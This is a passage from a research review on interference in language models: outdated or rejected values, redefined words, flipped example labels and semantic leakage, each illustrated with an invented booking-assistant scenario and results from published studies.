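The match is incomplete in two ways. First, a wrong mapping would also put a competitor ahead, so the tester still has to remove the mention and see whether the margin recovers. Second, the profiles cover only missing constraints, whereas the assistant in the booking chat put the wrong value in the cabin field. Queries whose only error was a superseded value were rare (1 to 29 per model).

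The .934 for deployment is less impressive than it looks, because the repair names the slot and deployment cases are defined as those where the right value isn't behind once the slot is named. Llama 8B still scored only .486, perhaps because the repair keeps the model's own draft while the measurement uses a standard one. The .478 for structure is more surprising, because it means that in nearly half of those cases Qwen could supply the right value even though the readout had found no sign of the slot.

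Omissions that fit no profile, classed as ambiguous, make up 32% of the total in Qwen 7B and 24% to 47% across the seven models with complete results. Binding accounts for only 3% to 9%. Deployment ranges from 11% in Mistral 7B to 55% in OLMo 7B, so the mix in one model is a poor predictor of the mix in another.

A longer run with simulated users gives a better idea of how often a model writes the old value instead of the new one. Dokme and Heck found 753 changes for Qwen 7B and 884 for Llama 8B in which the user had stated both values. Qwen wrote the old value in 29 of these cases (4%) and Llama in 121 (14%). When Dokme and Heck hid the old mention and let the model write the query again, Qwen gave the new value in 17 of its 29 cases and Llama in 47 of its 121. Hiding random text corrected 3 of the Qwen cases and 8 of the Llama cases.

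The old mention therefore caused a good part of these errors, though not clearly all of them. Hiding it did little damage elsewhere: it broke 2 of Qwen's 692 correct answers, while hiding the current value broke 624. This repair relies on annotations that identify the old value, which a working assistant doesn't have. (Dokme and Heck's State–Action Controller, a remedy that edits the query instead, doesn't need them.)

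### When a value changes many times

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when something learned earlier gets in the way of recalling something learned later. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard memory experiment to language models. The model reads a stream of key-value pairs, such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", in which each key keeps receiving new values. It then has to give the latest value of every key. The main experiment used 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, in mixed order.

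Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values per key:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(values per key)

In this formula, a and b differ between models. Going from 10 values to 20 lowers accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Accuracy declined most slowly in the largest models and was still relatively high at 400 values, where it had fallen to zero for nearly all of the next-largest group.

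The errors changed as the stream grew. When each key had few values, a wrong answer was usually a value from shortly before the latest one. With more values per key, the models also gave much older values and occasionally ones that had never appeared. With the most, they often gave either a value that had never appeared or one of the first few values for that key.

More values also make the text longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. To control for length, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 values each and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect when it reported two keys and below 5% when it reported all 46. Neither the text length nor the number of old values changed, so neither alone can explain the drop. The experiment shows that reporting many keys at once is hard, but it doesn't isolate the harm done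 by each old value.

Telling the models to forget the earlier values of a key improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values per key, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Asking a model to say where the answer was did not help. Models could correctly state that it was at the end and still give an old value. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, so they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

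Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar stream but asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Both questions followed the same kind of text, so their scores can be compared directly. With three values per key, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

Every model recalled the first value better than the latest over the whole range, and the difference was very large (Cohen's d = 1.73). Earlier values thus interfered more with recall of later ones than the reverse. The gap varied a lot between models, so a strong preference for early values is not inevitable. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

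When the models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value of the same key in 56.1% of cases, no value in 42.5%, and an invented value in 0.2%.

Chattaraj and Raj write that more than 97% of incorrect retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty. That figure pools both questions and appears to count only explicit refusals as a sign. Refusals made up 8.6% of the cases in which a model gave no latest value, or roughly 360 of all 15,162 errors, so just under 98% of errors were not refusals. The same calculation for the latest value alone gives about 96%. But a missing answer also warns the user, so the errors that would go unnoticed in a booking are mainly those in which the model gives an older value as the current one.

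The two papers disagree about model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted old values better, and their regression on size and context length explained 26% of the differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 6%, which was not statistically significant. They point out that many models in their sample use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total parameter count overstates those models' capacity. The sizes they used for commercial models are also estimates.

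The two papers also disagree about invented values, and neither settles the question. Wang and Sun found these values increasingly often in long streams. Chattaraj and Raj excluded runs from which they could extract fewer than half of the answers, which may have removed some of the worst output.

A booking chat is much easier than either test because a user changes the cabin once or twice, not 300 times. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the kind of error to expect, giving an older value for the same slot, than of how often it occurs.

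### Proposals the user rejects

A user may also ask about business class and then decide against it. The rejected value never applied, so this case is closer to the remark about the sister. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rejected changes with accepted ones on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. In one example, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead. The total should fall from $300 to $150 if she accepts the change and stay at $300 if she rejects it.

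Each task runs over several messages and has four versions: one with nothing added, one with two clarifying questions, one with an accepted change and one with a rejected change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for individual models combine the published results for the four kinds of task.

| Model | Nothing added | Clarification | Accepted change | Rejected change |
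|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 31.9 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| Average of eight models | 55.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |

On average, accuracy falls by 8 points after a proposed change is rejected and by more than 4 after a harmless clarification, so the rejected proposal itself, rather than the extra conversation, can account for only the remaining 3.6 points. GPT-5.6 Luna loses 9 points after a rejection and 2 after clarification, while Claude Sonnet 5 loses more after clarification than after a rejection, entirely because of the programming tasks.

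The difference between clarifications and rejected proposals is clearer when they are repeated. In four models, four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8 points, while four rejected proposals lowered it by 21. A proposal and its rejection also lowered average accuracy, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the whole task was in a single message.

Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model solved with nothing added but failed after a change was proposed. When the change was rejected, 60% of the failed answers contained the rejected proposal, and when it was accepted, 31% contained the old requirement. This is consistent with models treating whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. But an answer can contain a rejected number for other reasons, so these percentages don't measure how many errors the mention caused.

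Other tests of changing requests mix several difficulties. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that GPT-5.5's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six changes. Only two of the changes replaced an earlier value, while two added information and two switched the task. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep following instructions over 50 turns. Accuracy declined even when a single instruction applied throughout. Replacing an instruction restored accuracy at first, but accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start.

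### Knowing that a request no longer applies

A model can report the current request correctly and still act on the old one. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to list, before answering, which formatting rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. On familiar kinds of rule, the trained model got this list exactly right in 92% of turns. Yet it followed withdrawn rules 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the original model.

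How often a model acts on a withdrawn request depends heavily on the model and the number of requests. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to add several extra functions to a program and later withdrew one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still added the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when there were two requests and in 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, made no such errors, so a high rate in an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about a larger one.

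Reminding a model of a withdrawn rule can make it more likely to follow that rule. Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained Llama an accurate list of the rules in force, and it followed withdrawn rules 15% of the time. When they added the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the rate rose to 38%. Zhu, by contrast, found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced such errors in Qwen3-8B, so the wording or the number of reminders may matter. In the booking chat, a summary that says "economy, not business" mentions business again, so it needs to be tested against one that says only "economy".

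## Words and labels given a new meaning in the prompt

The competing value doesn't have to appear in the conversation. Suppose the form's description in the invented booking chat says that "standard" means a premium economy seat. The user asks for a standard seat, and the assistant enters "economy". That value comes from the ordinary meaning of "standard", which the model learned in training and which the definition was meant to replace.

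A tester can't check for this by deleting a remark, because the troublesome word is part of the request. The tester could instead use a comparison based on the Stroop task.

### A Stroop test for definitions

In the Stroop task, the right answer for a word printed in blue ink is "blue", whether the word is "red" or one unrelated to colour. Any extra errors with "red" therefore come from that word's meaning.

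*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) makes the same comparison for definitions. In the main example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", according to the prompt, which ends with an unfinished sentence that calls for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the competitor is "hospital", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A neutral control replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has only weak associations, such as "class". The model should answer "forest" in both versions, but only "doctor" is strongly associated with "hospital".

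The measure is a difference between two margins:

margin = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = average margin with neutral words − margin with "doctor"

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Google, the margin averages 16.64 with six neutral words and falls to 8.03 with "doctor". The difference of 8.61 is the interference, and it divides the odds in favour of "forest" by about 5,500. But "forest" is still about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so a test that only checked which word scored higher would mark the model correct and miss the interference.

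The word "forest" appears once in each version of the prompt, so any boost from being mentioned should largely cancel out. The mention helps the right answer here, whereas in the booking chat it helps the wrong one. The design is odd in that "forest" isn't the only good answer. If "doctor" means "forest", "tree" is at least as good a related word. The scores measure which of two words a model prefers, so they don't show how often it would write something acceptable.

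Wang tested 176 redefined words, each in four wordings, on 11 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the "doctor" example is much stronger than a typical case. Interference was positive in 95% of cases in OLMo-1B but only 61% in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

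The table shows the four kinds of redefinition. The last column shows how much interference rises with each additional unit of ordinary preference for the competitor, a measure explained below.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Competitor | Average interference | Cases with interference | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 70% | 0.03 |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 92% | 0.20 |
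| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 86% | 0.15 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 84% | 0.19 |

The form that redefines "standard" is closest to the last row. The definition interfered more when presented as the rule of a game (3.15) than as a glossary entry (2.06) or a term in a technical document (1.75).

Instruction tuning lowered average interference in the three pairs of models with 7 or 9 billion parameters, for example from 2.33 to 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B, but raised it in the two pairs of smaller models.

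To measure the ordinary preference, Wang asked for a word related to "doctor" without giving any definition and subtracted the log-probability of "forest" from that of "hospital". A larger difference predicted more interference for three of the four kinds of redefinition. For unrelated words, a difference of 15 would mean about 2 units more interference than a difference of 5. Someone writing a glossary can use this measurement to quickly find risky terms before using them.

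The slope for opposites was indistinguishable from zero, and the reason isn't clear. The prompts for opposites asked for a synonym, while the others asked for a related word, so the difference may come from the question rather than the kind of redefinition.

### Lowering the competitor is not enough

Wang then used activation patching to see what would restore the lost margin in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. All the test items were opposites, such as "small" defined as "big", and all showed interference to begin with. The patch copied internal states from the neutral prompt into the prompt with "small" at three positions:

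1. the word that the prompt defines ("small")
2. the meaning it receives ("big")
3. the defined word where it appears again in the question ("small")

Recovery is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched margin − margin with "small") / (neutral margin − margin with "small")

Copying all three states restored 92% to 106% of the loss. At the same layer, the best pair, which was always the two occurrences of "small", restored 59% to 89%. This is partly expected, because the two prompts differ at exactly those positions, so copying the states early in the network is almost the same as replacing "small" with the neutral word.

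The state at "big" is more interesting because the word is the same in both prompts. Wang replaced only this state with one from another test item and kept the other two copied states. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average margin was lower than with no patch. The table shows how the two logits changed in Gemma-2-2B.

| Source of the state at the definition's meaning | Right answer | Competitor | Margin |
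|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Another item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

In all five models, the unsuccessful patch lowered the competitor's score more than the successful patch did. It failed because it lowered the right answer's score even further. Anyone who recorded only the competitor's score would rank the two patches in the wrong order, so researchers testing a repair should report both scores and the margin.

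The result is weaker evidence of how the model stores a definition, because the other item usually had a different right answer and its state may just have overwritten "big" with a word such as "cold". Wang notes that a fairer control would take the state from an item with the same right answer. As usual with raw logits, the change in the margin is stronger evidence than either of the other columns.

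### The colour task in text

The original Stroop task can also be turned into text, with a written label in place of coloured ink. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave this version to 54 open-weight models, which had to name the colour in the label and ignore the colour word. Both colours are in the prompt, so the competitor is a mentioned value, as in the booking chat.

| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict | Answers with the word itself when they conflict |
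|---|---|---|---|
| Models | .926 | .555 | .376 |
| People | .976 | .925 | .042 |

The first two columns of numbers show accuracy. When the word and colour conflicted, the models gave the word itself in about 84% of their errors, so most errors were not random.

Conflict raised the models' error rate by .371 and people's by .051, an excess of .320 for the models. In the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, the excess was .043, with a 95% interval from −.031 to .142, and three of the nine showed more interference than people. This implies an average excess of about .38 in the 45 smaller models. But Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and interference when they fitted a trend across all model sizes. Size alone is not a good reason to skip testing a model for interference, because the large models are few and vary a lot.

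The comparison with people is rougher than it looks in the table. The human figures come from people who saw coloured words and had limited time to respond, and nobody took the text version. Hou and colleagues did not test any closed models.

Telling a model to ignore a distracting word may make the distraction worse. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on pictures of colour words in conflicting ink. The model named the ink colour correctly 60.0% of the time when the prompt only asked for it, and 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. The two prompts differed in other ways too, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across further wordings.

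### Definitions in stronger models

Larger models used to be worse at following some definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which performance falls as models grow, includes prompts that redefine π as 462 and then ask for its first digit. The model must choose between 4, the right answer, and 3. In more than half of the model families, the largest model scored no better than chance.

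*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested newer models on 1,244 of these items. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 63.0%. Both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time when the prompt contained no redefinition, so they were responding to the definition.

The strongest of these models rarely fail to apply a short, explicit definition. But these results are only counts of answers, and Gemma's "forest" would also have counted as a success. It is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra has large or narrow margins on such items.

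Stronger models have made errors with redefined symbols. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) told three models that AB means A + B, where "+" is logical "or", and asked them to simplify AB + A′B. Under that definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, the result under the ordinary meaning of AB, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used the definition.

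Claude made a different error. The prompt described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate, and Claude rejected the description. Whether this was a failure is debatable, because the sentence could equally be read as a mistake about NAND gates or as a new definition. On redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% (six of seven correct) and Gemini scored 71.4% (five of seven). With only one response per question, these differences are too small to rank the models.

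### Later text can undo a definition

A model may follow a new definition at first but stop following it after the next sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested 870 ordered pairs of words in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In their example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then asks it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over all pairs, such an instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

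They then added one sentence between the instruction and the question. An ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs was enough to make "mouse" the preferred answer again. Without the redefinition, added sentences had little effect.

Contextual entrainment may explain part of this, since both kinds of sentence that reversed the preference mention the competitor. But it can't explain why the ordinary sentence about a mouse lowered the probability of "mouse" when the instruction had made "mouse" the right answer to a question about posting a letter. A mention should have raised that probability. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest a different explanation, that the model treats how a later sentence uses a word as evidence of what the word means.

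The instruction can also be read in two ways. It covers how to interpret "letter" when reading, not which word to write for a small rodent, so a person might follow it and still complete the sentence with "mouse".

A sensible test for a booking assistant would place ordinary uses of "standard" between the definition and the request, then check whether "premium" remains the most likely answer. A test that puts the definition immediately before the request could miss the problem.

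### When the definition never reaches the model

A model may also use the ordinary meaning because it never received the new one. Wu and Xiao give the example of a distribution contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list.

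The table compares kinds of words by the percentage of wrong answers to four-choice questions. The questions used vocabularies invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and did not include the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

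Familiar words caused more errors than invented ones, probably because an invented word doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer. In these cases the mapping itself is wrong, because the model lacks the information it needs to get it right.

Asking the model again is a poor way to detect these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly, and for 93 of those 229 it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. When common words were redefined, its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance as a guide to which answers were wrong.

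Supplying the original definitions raised the model's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term before answering, without seeing the source, accuracy reached only 70.8%.

Errors on real contracts were harder to correct. The definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 answers but making 83 correct ones wrong. Some definitions depend on other parts of the contract, and some of the questions were faulty. One author reviewed 27 questions from the four collections, many chosen because two models disagreed about the answer, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported by the source.

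A tester should first check the exact input the model received. Software that searches long documents often gives the model only a few passages, and in Wu and Xiao's contract searches, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

### Examples with swapped labels

A prompt can also change the meaning of words without defining them. Suppose it contains several film reviews, with "negative" after each favourable one and "positive" after each unfavourable one. A model that follows the examples should label the next favourable review "negative". Both labels appear in the examples, so a preference for words in the prompt can't by itself explain why a model would reverse them.

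Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels on 16 examples of each class in the prompt but kept the true labels for scoring. On a two-way task, accuracy well below 50% means the model followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with flipped ones. If the model had reversed every answer it gave with correct examples, its accuracy would have been 9.7%.

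The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, never fell clearly below 50%. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions followed the flip no better than random guessing would. Instruction tuning doesn't always have that effect, since text-davinci-002 was one of OpenAI's instruction-following models. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a remedy, which is further training on examples with arbitrary labels. This training made three sizes of the instruction-tuned PaLM better at following flipped labels, by an average of 26.5% to 34.0%, although it included no flipped labels.

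Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that small models can't follow flipped labels in the prompt at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across eight tasks and eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. But the paper counts an override only when the model's prediction equals both the true label and the flipped one. For a favourable review, the answer would have to be both "positive" and "negative". The condition is also impossible to meet in the tasks with three or four labels, because the flip changes every label. The rate would therefore be zero even for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

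The ordinary accuracy figures are more useful, and the table shows them for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels. As in the earlier experiment, scores well below 50% mean that the model followed the flipped labels.

| Model | 1 flipped example | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 92.5 |
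| Gemma-3-4B, tuned | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, tuned | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 93.1 |

With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the flipped labels 52.6% of the time. With eight correct examples, its accuracy was 92.5%, so the flipped examples weakened the labels' old meaning. But 52.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it doesn't show that the model learned the new meaning. The base version followed the flipped labels more often, in 62.6% of cases. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, Mistral-7B-Instruct followed them in 63.0% of cases.

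These are partial reversals in models that supposedly can't reverse at all. Accuracy was also still falling in all four models at eight examples, the most tested and a quarter of the number that Wei and colleagues used on two-way tasks. The results support the narrower conclusion that a few flipped examples don't reliably change what a label means in small models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also counts against the stronger claim. It scored answers against the flipped labels and found that every model tested, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn the new labels from examples.

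The choice of label words in the examples can matter more than their meaning. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models eight examples all labeled "cat" and then described a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when both labels appeared equally often. Eight identical labels are fair evidence that the answer is always "cat", so this result alone does not clearly show an error. But when the labels were various nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Examples that all show business-class bookings could have a similar effect on the cabin field.

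With enough examples, a model can follow a new pattern while still representing the old one strongly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged the days of the week in a new circular order and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences built from pairs of neighbouring days. The model learned to predict the new neighbours well, but the usual order of the week still dominated its internal states, and the new order appeared only in weaker components.

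## When a mentioned word steers the answer without being repeated

Suppose the form in the invented booking chat also has a field for extras. After the remark about the sister's business-class flight, the assistant correctly enters "economy" for the cabin but adds "lounge access" under extras, which the user never asked for. Without the remark, it leaves the extras field empty. A tester who searches the form for "business" will miss this error, because the remark led the assistant to add something associated with business class without repeating the word.

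In *semantic leakage*, a prompt word's associations influence an answer that the word should not affect. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When they gave GPT-4o the unfinished text "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". A word can also influence the answer through a meaning that the prompt doesn't use. In another prompt, a woman gets cold feet before speaking and hurts part of her body a day later, and GPT-4o answered that she hurt her ankle. But people often hurt their ankles, so a single answer like this proves little without a comparison.

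### The leak rate

Gonen and colleagues pair each test prompt with a control that leaves out the suspect word, which they call the concept. For "He likes yellow. He works as a", the control is "He works as a". They then measure how close in meaning each answer is to "yellow". For this they use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. Each pair receives a score:

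- 1 if the test answer is closer to the concept than the control answer is
- 0 if the control answer is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

The *leak rate* is the average score as a percentage. Here is a small example with invented answers and similarities:

| Concept | Control answer | Test answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | teacher (.20) | school bus driver (.35) | 1 |
| koalas | pizza (.15) | eucalyptus leaves (.50) | 1 |
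| ants | pizza (.12) | sushi (.10) | 0 |
| doctor | "Imagine" (.08) | "Imagine" (.08) | 0.5 |

The leak rate is 2.5 / 4 = 62.5%. If the concept had no effect, the test and control answers would be closer to it about equally often, and the rate over many pairs would be about 50%. A rate of 75% therefore means that about half of the answers leak, not three quarters, if every leaking answer scores 1 and the others average 0.5. The rate also doesn't reflect the size of each difference, so "sushi" losing to "pizza" by .02 counts as much as "eucalyptus leaves" winning by .35.

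Gonen and colleagues tested 109 prompts on 13 models from the GPT and Llama families. Every model's leak rate was above 50% with each of three similarity measures, but the rates varied by measure. GPT-4's leak rate was 61.2% with SentenceBERT, 70.8% with BERTScore and 84.4% with an OpenAI embedding model. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst models on any single measure, so leak rates are comparable only when they are calculated with the same measure.

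Two people who didn't know the study's purpose also judged which answer in each pair was closer to the concept. Llama-3 70B Instruct had a leak rate of 66.7% by their judgements, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% by the automatic measures. The two people agreed with each other fairly well (a rank correlation of .68, where 1 is perfect), but their judgements correlated with BERTScore at only .39. The leakage in this model is therefore not just a product of the embeddings, though the embeddings seem to overstate it and are unreliable for judging a single answer.

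The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. For Llama-3 8B, for example, the rate measured with BERTScore rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. In Liu and Chu's factual tests, tuning had made models less susceptible to an irrelevant sentence. The results may differ because those tests asked for facts with one right answer, such as a capital city, while a question about a man's job could have almost any answer. Gonen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that tuning rewards specific, informative answers, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher".

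### Smaller models and the limits of the measure

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected smaller models to leak less because they would have learned fewer associations. Smilga tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the 109 original prompts and 720 new ones about colours. The table gives leak rates in percent.

| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
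|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 billion | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model has the lowest rate in three of the four columns, but the rate doesn't rise steadily with size. The 3-billion-parameter model's high scores come mostly from literal repetition, which a search for the mentioned word would catch. For example, after a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles "tangerine orange" too. The two smallest models often gave the same continuation, such as a "tree in the yard", whatever colour the earlier sentence mentioned. They scored lower partly because that sentence had little effect on them, which would be a disadvantage if it were relevant.

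The measure also counts some reasonable answers as leaks. Given a prompt in which the house was painted green and she saw something, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "green house", which counts as a leak even though it refers back to the house. Smilga also points out that associations can make a text richer and more varied.

Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, object that the similarity between a single word and a whole sentence has no clear meaning. They instead measured the mood of the answer with a sentiment classifier. After "She received an angry phone call", for example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct continued "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about the woman's husband. Within each model family, larger models leaked less mood. There is therefore no general rule about size and leakage, though this result doesn't contradict Smilga's,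 since a model could carry over more associations and less mood.

### Someone else's preference

The strongest defence of the models' answers is that a writer who says a man likes yellow and then mentions his job probably has a reason for putting the two together, so a reader may look for a connection. Gonen and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers but not to write their own, so their study doesn't show how often people would make the same connection.

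Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, weakened the connection by asking about someone other than the person with the preference. They compared "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is" with "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", using 246 concepts and nine models, most of them small and open-weight. All nine still had leak rates above 50% when the names differed, and four leaked more than when the names matched. So the leaks didn't come only from guesses about what sort of person Henry was. In the booking chat, "business" may likewise steer the answer even though the sister, not the user, flew business.

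The defence from coherence still has some force, because a story that mentions Henry and Michael together may invite a link between them. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Chen, West and Gonen used places and activities that people associate with one gender, then asked for the likely gender of an unspecified person. In one version the person shopped at a cosmetics store, which is weak evidence about gender. In the other the person walked past it, which is hardly evidence at all. Even so, when the person only came near something associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%.

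They also measured how the sentence changed the odds of "She" against "He" as the next word in four base models. Engaging with the place or activity shifted the log-odds toward the stereotype by 0.81 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Merely encountering it shifted them by 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9, so most of the effect remained even when the place or activity had no real connection to the person.

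*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect with pronouns that refer to someone else. In the paper, a mechanic tells a customer that "her" car will be ready, and the model then chooses "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than gender stereotypes about the job did. Some of this could be copying, with "her" prompting "she". But in 19% to 52% of the cases, depending on the model, a statistical test found that the choice depended on the customer's pronoun in a way that a uniform habit of repeating it couldn't explain.

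### Secret words in stories

Leakage can be hard to see in longer text because each sentence may look normal on its own. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked them to write short stories without mentioning it or hinting at it. The secret word never appeared in the stories.

To look for subtler traces, Holtzman and West showed a second copy of the model two stories with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The copy was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. When the word was "lighthouse", for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

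The readers in this experiment were models, not people. Opus matched the secrets to DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, so a model can detect the traces without recognising its own style.

GPT-5.4 scored 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that the secret still affected the writing but led the reader to choose the wrong story. The evidence for that is weak, because all 420 comparisons for each model used the same 15 words. With GPT-5.4, the reader was always right about "entropy" and never about "bracket", so a different set of words could easily have moved the average above 50%.

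A stronger instruction pushed the stories away from the secret word instead of making them neutral. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the word, the reader usually chose the other story, and accuracy fell to between 9% and 30% for six of the seven models. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate and drives off at over ninety. A reader who knew about the instruction could do well by choosing the story that seemed to fit the word less. The instruction did make the word itself much harder to name, with correct guesses falling from 45 in 210 attempts to 2.

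Giving the model a decoy word to focus on moved some of the leakage to that word. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy was recognisable 71% of the time.

The amount of leakage also depended on how much freedom the task left. Short jokes showed no leakage, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret word was. For 11 of the 15 words, Opus told the joke about atoms making everything up. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A cabin field leaves even less freedom than a joke, so this kind of leakage is more likely in a trip summary or a hotel recommendation.

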